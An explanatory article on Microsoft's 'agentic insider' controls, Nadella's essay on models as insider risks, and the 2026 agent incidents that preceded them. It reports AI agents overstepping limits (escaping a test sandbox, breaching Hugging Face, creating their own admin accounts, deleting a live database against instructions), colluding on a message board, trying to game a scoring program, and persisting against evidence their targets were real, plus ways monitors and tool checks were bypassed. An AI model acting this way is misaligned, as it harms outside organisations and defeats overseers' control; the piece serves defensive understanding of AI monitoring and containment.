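# Microsoft's Guardian Agents and the October 2026 expansion of Project Perception

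## What Microsoft announced on October 19, 2026

On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced a set of security tools for companies with AI agents in their systems. The tools find these agents, give each one a risk score that changes as it works, remove its permissions as the score rises, and assign other AI agents, which Microsoft calls Guardian Agents, to supervise it. Microsoft argues that a company cannot assume an agent is safe just because the company installed it or because no attacker has tampered with it. Hayete Gallot, the executive vice president of Microsoft Security, wrote that the most advanced AI models, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", as Firoz reported in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (2026). Microsoft uses the term "agentic insider" for an agent viewed this way.

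### What an agent is and how it gets its access

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps itself, using tools, data and accounts that someone has given it. Companies now use agents for jobs such as processing expenses, according to Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026). Suppose an employee forwards a hotel receipt to such an agent. The agent reads the date and amount, checks the hotel limit in the company's travel policy, enters the expense in the accounting system, and then either schedules the payment or asks a manager to review it. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, rather than following an order set by a programmer. If the receipt has no date, for example, the agent may email the employee or search the employee's calendar.

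To carry out those steps, the agent must be able to read a mailbox and the policy documents and write to the accounting system. It also needs tools, which are interfaces that let a model make other software do things such as send an email or create a payment. An administrator can set up an account for the agent, much as for a new employee, and give it permissions. Alternatively, the agent can run on an employee's computer under that employee's sign-in, in which case it can usually open whatever the employee can. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex commonly work this way.

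The difference matters because companies use identities to track who did what. In security, an identity is the record a sign-in system uses to recognise a person or program and decide what to allow. If the expense agent uses an employee's identity, the log shows that the employee opened the payroll file, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent did it. If the agent has its own identity, its actions are logged separately, and an administrator can block it without locking the employee out.

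Companies decide separately how much access to give that identity. The usual rule is least privilege: a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The expense agent should be able to read receipts and write expense entries, but not see salaries. Enterprise agents often have more access than they need, and their numbers are growing fast, as Riley noted in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (2026). Convenience is probably one reason, since a single broad permission is quicker to grant than ten narrow ones and an agent that is often refused access isn't much use. Microsoft has warned that excess permissions "amplify the blast radius of simple mistakes". For example, an expense agent that attaches the wrong file to an email might send a colleague the salary list if it can read the whole shared drive, but only the wrong receipt if it can read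 nothing else.

Some companies check for this before deploying an agent. In *AI agents are the new insider threat*, an article from the identity vendor Okta, Rasmussen says the security team at the grocery delivery company Instacart looks at what data an agent is meant to use, the minimum access it needs for that, and whether its permissions match.

Microsoft's announcement also repeatedly uses the terms "sandbox" and "security telemetry." A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do, because a program running inside it can reach the rest of the machine or the network only through openings that an administrator has allowed. Security telemetry is the stream of records that security software collects about a company's systems, such as who signed in and from where, which files a program opened, and which outside addresses it contacted. Someone can use these records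 to notice that an agent is doing damage or is about to.

### Insider risk, with and without people

Insider risk is the danger that someone or something with legitimate access to an organisation's systems causes harm, by intent, mistake or compromise. The idea long predates AI agents, and Microsoft already sells a product for the human version, Insider Risk Management, in Purview, its data protection and compliance suite. According to Microsoft's *securing ai* page, Insider Risk Management looks for risky behaviour by users before it leads to an incident, while a related product, Data Loss Prevention, protects sensitive data. The October announcement extends the Insider Risk Management approach from employees to software.

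The comparison between agents and human insiders is imperfect. *The New Insider* (Sarig, 2026) lists four assumptions that made human insiders manageable: each person has one identity, works at human speed, faces personal consequences, and behaves predictably. Sarig argues that none of them holds for agents. An employee may run several agents at once, and an agent that misreads the travel policy can apply the error to a month of claims before anyone reviews the first. An agent also can't be deterred by the threat of losing a job. Sarig was writing for Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, and the fourth assumption seems overstated, since people aren't that predictable either. The points about speed and consequences are harder to dismiss, because much of insider security relies on deterrence and on the time a person needs to do serious harm, and a company can't count on either with an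 agent.

Microsoft has offered figures to suggest that the problem is already widespread. ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026) reported Microsoft research finding that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents in daily operations. In *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, Igor Sakhnov, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for identity, predicted that companies might have more autonomous agents than human users by 2026. Neither claim shows how much access the agents have. A company with one agent that summarises meetings could count towards the 80%, and Sakhnov's claim was a forecast. Both also come from a company that sells products to address the problem. They are decent evidence that agents are common in large companies, but only weakly indicate how dangerous those agents are.

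### The products and how the new parts fit together

Microsoft spread the new features across its existing products, which makes the announcement hard to follow without the names:

- Microsoft 365 E7 is a subscription for organisations that includes Agent 365.
- Agent 365 lets administrators see, govern and secure the agents in their company. In June 2026 Microsoft extended it from agents in the cloud to agents on employees' own machines, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026).
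- Defender is Microsoft's family of products for detecting and stopping attacks, and a main source of telemetry.
- Entra is its system for sign-in and access. Entra Agent ID is the part that gives an agent an identity.
- Project Perception is a security system made of cooperating AI agents, which Microsoft introduced in July 2026.

Project Perception borrows its structure from human security teams. *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* (Millward, 2026) describes three teams of agents: a red team that simulates attackers, a blue team that defends, and a green team that repairs the weaknesses the others find. The Guardian Agents are a new team that watches a company's other agents.

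The new parts form a sequence that starts with discovery. Microsoft's tools can now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' machines, 35 of them new with this launch. Microsoft is extending Entra Agent ID to give identities to these agents and to unknown agents that its sensors detect. Each agent then gets a risk score, Dynamic Agent Risk, which draws on telemetry from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. Dynamic Conditional Access uses this score to determine what the agent may still do. The Guardian Agents add supervision on top of these controls.

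If the expense agent started opening payroll records after months of ordinary work, the score would rise, according to Riley's description of the system, because the agent's behaviour had drifted from what its user or organisation intended. The system might first limit the agent to read-only access. If the score kept rising, the agent's more consequential actions would need a person's approval, and at the top of the scale the system would isolate or stop it. Meanwhile, the change in score would prompt the Guardian Agents to investigate, and they could recommend containment or apply it themselves.

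Two further parts apply before anything looks wrong. Dynamic Permissions grants an agent the permissions it needs for one task and revokes them when the task ends. The agent never has more authority than the person it works for. The Microsoft Execution Container is a sandbox in which an agent can run, with monitoring outside the sandbox so that the agent can't switch it off.

Most of this applies conventional security controls to a new kind of user. Lagonsin describes the concept in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (2026) as applying fixed controls to systems that do not always behave in fixed ways. An access rule that blocks writing above a certain score is a fixed control, but the Guardian Agents are not, because they are also AI agents. Gallot expressed distrust of AI models and made no exception for those that supervise others.

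### The two posts of that day

Microsoft made the announcement in two blog posts by different executives, though much of the press coverage treats them as one. In "Securing the agentic insider", Gallot argues that companies have thought a lot about outsiders who attack them with AI and much less about the AI they have let in themselves. Developers train models to attain results, and Gallot holds that this often leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure it is trained or judged by without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Developers have not optimised the models for judgement or an organisation's norms, so an agent may misbehave without any malice in the model or an attacker behind it. Gallot added that agents "will collaborate and collude with other agents to reach their objectives". Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite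 investing billions* connected this line to an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Gallot concludes from this that companies need controls that assess what an agent is trying to do before it acts, and supervision that works as fast as the agent. In the post, Gallot also calls for more insight into the reasoning that leads an agent to act, which goes beyond anything in the launch. Microsoft gave no date for that step, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026).

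The other post, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presents new capabilities in Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception for containing the risk from agents and adapting protection continuously. Its author, Nadim Abdo, is Microsoft's corporate vice president for identity and network access. EconoTimes reported that, according to Abdo, people limit the Guardian Agents' independence by setting the policies and approval boundaries.

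The posts call for different evidence, so it helps to consider them separately. Researchers outside Microsoft have studied whether advanced AI models in general hack their rewards or collude. Only tests of Dynamic Agent Risk itself can show whether it detects an expense agent accessing payroll. Gallot could be right about the models even if the tools in Abdo's post catch little, or wrong even if they catch a lot.

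### From July to November

Microsoft introduced Project Perception as a defence against attackers who use AI. Microsoft argued that such attackers work at machine speed and at falling cost, which makes smaller organisations worth attacking too, as Tredger reported in *Microsoft deploys agentic security system to combat AI-powered attacks* (2026). Less than three months later, Microsoft was offering the same system to guard against the danger from a company's own agents.

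- July 27, 2026: Microsoft introduces Project Perception, on the date given by SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026). It schedules a preview for August 3, which Millward calls private and Tredger calls public.
- October 10: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publishes an essay that urges companies to treat AI models as insider risks and to keep the safeguards outside the model.
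- October 19: Gallot's and Abdo's posts appear. Nadella writes on X the same day that the expansion of Project Perception puts the essay's principle into practice.
- November 17–20: Microsoft holds its Ignite conference in San Francisco, with talks and hands-on labs on securing agentic insiders. On November 18 Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reports that parts of the system are now generally available. It also has a new name, Microsoft Perception, as Tadros noted in *Microsoft Perception* (2026), so material from Ignite onwards may use that name for what the October posts call Project Perception.

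## The rogue-agent incidents before the launch

In the months before Microsoft's launch, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computers. The best-known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents running OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and into part of Hugging Face's systems, though no person had directed them to.

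### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It put the agents in sandboxes without internet access and intended each one to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

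Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up. Some that got stuck began leaving notes for each other on an internal server meant for installing software. The notes grew into a message board, where agents divided up work and shared passwords they had found. Of the tasks they discussed there during the incident, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

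The figure of 700 agents comes from an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and about 700 of those on the board took part in the attack. Windows Central wrote that some 700 agents "devised a way to hack" the platform, which overstates it a little because a few agents worked out how to get in and hundreds joined after reading about it on the board. The investigators mostly studied July 7 to 13 and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

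The two companies' early statements left the motive unclear. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, but the investigators concluded that most of the agents involved hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scoring program. These agents already had a way to produce the flags by cheating, but expected the program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

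Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and left the board, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. One agent objected to running code on Hugging Face's systems, then dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The incident fits well with Gallot's later claim that agents collude without anyone compromising them.

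### What the agents reached

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took full control of at least one machine, and in less than 13 hours went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed code in a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never went into use.

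Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the loss as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. In a later review, it found that the only customer-facing data affected was in five datasets holding solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The damage was small relative to the access, probably because the agents had a narrow goal. Someone with the same access who wanted to steal customer data or sabotage models could have done far more harm.

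The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its system for sorting through security telemetry, which uses a language model, connected the signals that revealed the attack. The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The attack was also fading by itself, as many of the test runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of July 12.

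When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know whose it was. Staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that Hugging Face could run on its own machines. Staff said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

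OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that responders traced a June 27 alert from a security tool to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked the software server offline, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

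The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and concerned strange activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI didn't say who discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

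Early on July 20, before that announcement, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 it had shut down every workload it had identified as using that family of research models. It later found one more version and shut it down on July 29. On August 18 it said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also admitted that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the details of the hack to be made available for study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

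OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It has since extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident was a fairly easy test. And people had already received alerts on June 27 and July 5 without understanding what they meant. A new rule probably addresses this problem better by requiring responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

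### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. These tests were also hacking exercises with a hidden flag. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a setup mistake involving an outside testing partner.

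- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, meaning data from a system in real use.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
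- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the review found the first signs of trouble, and notified the organisations four days later. By July 30 it had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

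In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth incident that the first review had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

The follow-up also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, since Claude thought its targets were simulated. It now says it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and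 had pursued their task recklessly. It also tested some new monitors that read the models' reasoning, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

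### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was separate from the pause it had announced in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

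### Agents doing ordinary work

Microsoft's customers mostly use agents for office work and programming, where the known incidents look more mundane. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent said it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

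In July 2026 OpenAI also described unwanted behaviour by an agent it was using internally, a model designed to work independently for very long periods. IT Brief UK reported that in one case the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop in its part of the computing system. The command timed out and did no damage. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on what had gone wrong, and restored access under monitoring. It said the first version of the controls was deliberately cautious and that it had since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

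### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, although the decision could slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Commission itself says only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. It sent those requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations.

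The EU's AI Act requires AI developers to be transparent and reduce risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the law exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

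The Commission is also looking into an earlier case from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. In September a spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

### Which incidents a customer's controls could have limited

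| Incident | Setting | Attacker behind the agent? | Excessive permissions? | Could a customer's controls have limited it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Laboratory test | No | Partly: many agents shared a credential, but they seized most of their access | No, it began in OpenAI's test systems |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July and September 2026 | Laboratory tests | No | Yes: internet access left open by mistake | No, they began in a test partner's systems |
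| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | Laboratory | None reported | Unclear | No, it happened at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Internal company use | No | Probably: it had permission to stop many programs | Yes, in a similar deployment |
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Business use | No | Yes: it could delete live data | Yes |

No attacker is known to have been behind any of these agents, which supports Microsoft's claim that an agent can do harm without one. The laboratory cases are weaker evidence of how often this will happen in an ordinary company, because OpenAI and Anthropic had removed safeguards and told the models to hack something. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler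 cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outside attackers, the threat Microsoft had originally designed Project Perception to address. Hugging Face had not installed the agents or given them accounts, so a system that scores a company's own agents would not have covered them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew fairly traditional lessons for defenders: isolate whatever runs code, and watch the credentials and machine identities that let an intruder get further.

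OpenAI's agents were insiders, and controls like Microsoft's might have helped. Automatically cutting an agent's access after the June 27 alert would not have depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. But these agents created administrator accounts for themselves, and permissions can't restrain an agent that can rewrite them. METR and Redwood's findings came out in the same week as OpenAI's report, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic believes a simpler remedy would have prevented all of its incidents, which was to cut the test environments off from the internet as intended.

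Microsoft's controls fit the Replit case best. An agent with read-only access to the live database couldn't have deleted anything from it, however it interpreted its instructions. But deleting a database can take a single command, so a rising risk score might have come too late. The company would have to restrict the agent's permissions before it starts work.

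## Satya Nadella's case for treating AI models as insider risks

Nine days before the launch, Nadella (2026) argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat the most advanced AI models as insider risks and keep the controls on them outside the models. The argument holds even if models are not malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Nadella wants companies to design for both.

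### From untraceable behaviour to outside controls

The essay starts from a difference between AI models and ordinary software. If an expense program pays a claim above the hotel limit, a programmer can find and correct the line of code that compares the amount with the limit. An AI agent that pays the same claim has no such line. The model may have misread the policy or followed a stray sentence on the receipt, and nobody can attribute its decision to particular training data or weights, the numbers set by training. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents describes the same difficulty for investigators, who may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating a single defect.

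The contrast is slightly overstated, since faults in large conventional systems can also take weeks to trace. But a programmer who finds such a fault can usually fix it for good, while nobody can guarantee a permanent fix for a fault in a model.

Companies nonetheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella argues that the companies remain responsible for the results, whatever the model's provider has told them. A trial in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) supports this. The researchers imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. They tried to write a safety case for the agent, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

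Google DeepMind had already argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its users did not intend. RobotCorp could not rely on that argument. It covered Google's internal use of the model, where Google could count on its own oversight, but a customer, in the study's words, "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Outside reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean damage above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's threshold was a $10 million loss or a single death.

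The study also recommends that providers give customers safety arguments to build on, including the conditions for using a model safely and the ways it is known to fail. Without these, every customer has to design its own controls and prove that they work, which the researchers found hard even for one imaginary company. Nadella asks less of providers, mainly that they make models' reasoning readable and disclose incidents. Microsoft is also a provider, as ITPro pointed out about an earlier Nadella essay.

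Nadella concludes from the customer's responsibility that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company can buy a model from anyone, but should decide for itself what the model may access and do. In practice, this means separating the model from the set of actions available to it and from its harness, the software that gives it instructions and carries out its tool calls. For example, if the accounting system enforces the expense agent's payment limit, the company can replace the model without changing the limit.

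Nadella accepts that models can usefully check each other, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model monitoring another. He therefore calls for deterministic controls, which always give the same answer to the same request.

### The seven principles

Nadella lists seven principles for such a system but gives each only a few sentences, so a company would have to work out most of the practical details itself.

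- Model diversity: No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. A company would need at least two suppliers, and might have a second model check every payment above a certain size. Two models can share a blind spot, so it would also have to measure whether they miss the same errors.
- Observing everything: Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, so that the company can reconstruct what happened without asking the model. The company would have to store its logs where the agent can't change them. It would probably need new kinds of records too, since Microsoft warns that standard security monitoring misses unusual patterns in a model's output.
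- Verifiability: The company should test the whole system continuously, including how it copes with failures, attacks and unusual cases. For the expense agent, it could keep a set of forged receipts, contradictory policies and emails with hidden instructions, and rerun the tests whenever the model or the software around it changes.
- Independent controls: The company should decide what a model can access and do. It would set permissions in its own sign-in and accounting systems rather than rely on a setting in the provider's product.
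- Independent auditability: A model should not supply the evidence for a review of its own work. An auditor would compare the expense agent's payments with bank records and original receipts, not with the agent's summary. Anthropic's first review of its own incidents fell short of this by relying on Claude's account.
- Containment: The company should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. That takes someone on duty with clear authority, and a stop command that works. In one of the coding agents they tested, Li, Huang and colleagues found in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a task could keep running after the agent's software reported that it had stopped.
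- Incident disclosure: After a failure, the company should promptly tell the people affected, and share with the industry what went wrong and which controls failed. It would need to settle in advance who decides, whom to contact and how much technical detail to release. Other companies get much of the benefit, so few are likely to share much unless their competitors do.

Someone also has to be willing to use the controls. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the ExploitGym tests on June 27, but decided to let them continue. Microsoft advises containing the harm from an AI incident before investigating it, which would have favoured stopping the tests.

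Most of the principles are familiar from security and auditing. Complete records and continuous testing would probably cost the most. A small company would likely buy both from a vendor such as Microsoft and would then have to trust the vendor's controls instead of the model.

### The reference monitor of 1972

Nadella traces the idea of outside controls to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. The essay doesn't name a source, but the principle closely matches the reference monitor, a concept that Anderson (1972) presented to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The report's second volume (Anderson, 1972) credits the underlying ideas to earlier work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others.

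The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly protected its computers by keeping outsiders away and clearing everyone inside to the highest level. The panel instead planned for a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who could write and run programs. The 1972 report is a good precedent for Nadella's argument because the threat it addressed was also an insider.

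A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It looks up what the user behind the program is allowed to do, in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might want to use. The expense agent's row would allow it to read receipts and the travel policy and to write expense entries. Its cell in the payroll column would be empty. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

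- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can alter offers no security.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, then security depends on those programs as well, and they have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The second volume equates this with being able to prove it correct.

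Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer of the time failed these conditions. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with that check switched off, even when acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had already broken into it several times.

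Nadella's version of the principle covers bypassing and tampering but not size. The essay's verifiability principle instead requires continuous testing, a weaker standard. Anderson doubted that hiring teams to attack a system could show it was secure. The owner could fix any flaw the teams found, but still wouldn't know whether the system was secure if they found none.

### Whether the conditions can hold for an AI agent

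A company can make an access check unavoidable by putting it in the operating system or the network, which every tool has to use. Current coding agents often fall short of this. Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were in individual tools. When the file-editing tool refused to write to a file, the agent could write to it through the command line instead.

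The researchers also compared agents with operating systems on 116 standard mechanisms and judged that only 11 had carried over intact. Most of the missing ones were protections. The researchers' explanation is that operating systems treat any running program as possibly hostile, while agent products treat the model as cooperative. A prompt instruction, such as one telling the agent not to open payroll files, meets none of Anderson's conditions. The model may not follow it, and nobody can verify in advance how the model will apply it.

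Whether a monitor is tamper-proof depends partly on how capable the agent is. An expense agent is unlikely to interfere with a monitor that runs on another machine under a separate account. But OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and created administrator accounts for themselves. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in whatever contains it. The size condition that Nadella left out therefore matters, since a smaller monitor has fewer places where flaws can go unnoticed.

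Fixed rules can meet the size condition, because a table of permissions and the code that reads it can be quite short. An AI model that judges whether an agent is behaving suspiciously, including a Guardian Agent, is too large to meet it. It may still catch things that fixed rules miss, but nobody can prove it correct in Anderson's sense.

Even a monitor that met all three conditions would check only whether an agent has permission, not whether it is doing what its user wanted. The expense agent is allowed to pay claims, so the monitor would also let it pay a fraudster who had fooled the agent with a forged receipt. In 1972, designers could assume that a program was acting for a known user. An agent's model receives the user's request together with the contents of files and the text of incoming emails, and Li and colleagues point out that it can't tell the request from the rest.

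*Kairos* (2026), a proposal for a monitor for AI agents, explains why a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. It has to decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, often without knowing what the user intended. The paper proposes letting the monitor also hold an action, keeping the agent's changes in a staging area until further checks determine whether to apply them. This should suit expense payments, which can usually wait until the end of the day, but it is less suitable for urgent work or tasks in which each step depends on a real response to the previous one.

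### How far the comparison with employees goes

The controls that limit an employee's access carry over well to agents. Nadella lists identity, limited privileges, activity logs and containment boundaries, all of which companies have used for decades. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, distinguishes capability from delegation. A bank doesn't let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant, but many companies give an agent both a job and broad authority with a single click.

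The comparison can also reveal risks that engineers have overlooked. The RobotCorp researchers checked their safety case against guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They found they had given little attention to leaks of commercial secrets, and had not considered that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious outsider get access.

Treating models as insiders works less well for controls that depend on an insider's reasons for behaving. Deterrence is the clearest example, as Sarig argued. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) calls for new defences where companies have relied mainly on deterrence. Legal liability also differs, because a company can sue an employee who steals from it but can't sue an agent. The company may recover some losses from the provider if the contract allows, and it still has to answer to its own customers.

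Speed weakens the controls that depend on people. A manager who approves five large payments a day can look at each one. If an agent submits 500, the manager will probably start approving them without reading them, and the approval step will no longer catch much.

Agents running the same model are also likely to share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one is more likely to fool the rest than it would be with human employees. Banks often require two people to approve a large transfer, partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same theft. Two copies of one model offer much less protection, which is a good argument for Nadella's principle of model diversity.

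An agent can also change suddenly, because a provider can replace the model behind it overnight while its identity and permissions stay the same. Months of good behaviour may then be little evidence of how the new version will act. Under RobotCorp's safety case, an agent loses the right to add code to the product after any change to its model, harness or permissions, and may only propose code until the new version passes the tests.

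In some ways, though, a company has more power over an agent than over an employee. It can test the agent on thousands of invented claims before giving it real ones, remove its access between tasks, and shut it down without an employment dispute. Companies that manage agents exactly as they manage staff would give up some of their best controls.

### The decision to set alignment aside

Nadella proposes to start with containment while "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", the problem of getting AI models to pursue what people intend. This makes practical sense because a company that buys a model usually can't change how its developer trained it, but can decide what to let it do. The same controls limit the damage from mistakes and from attackers who take over an agent, both of which could happen even with a well-aligned model.

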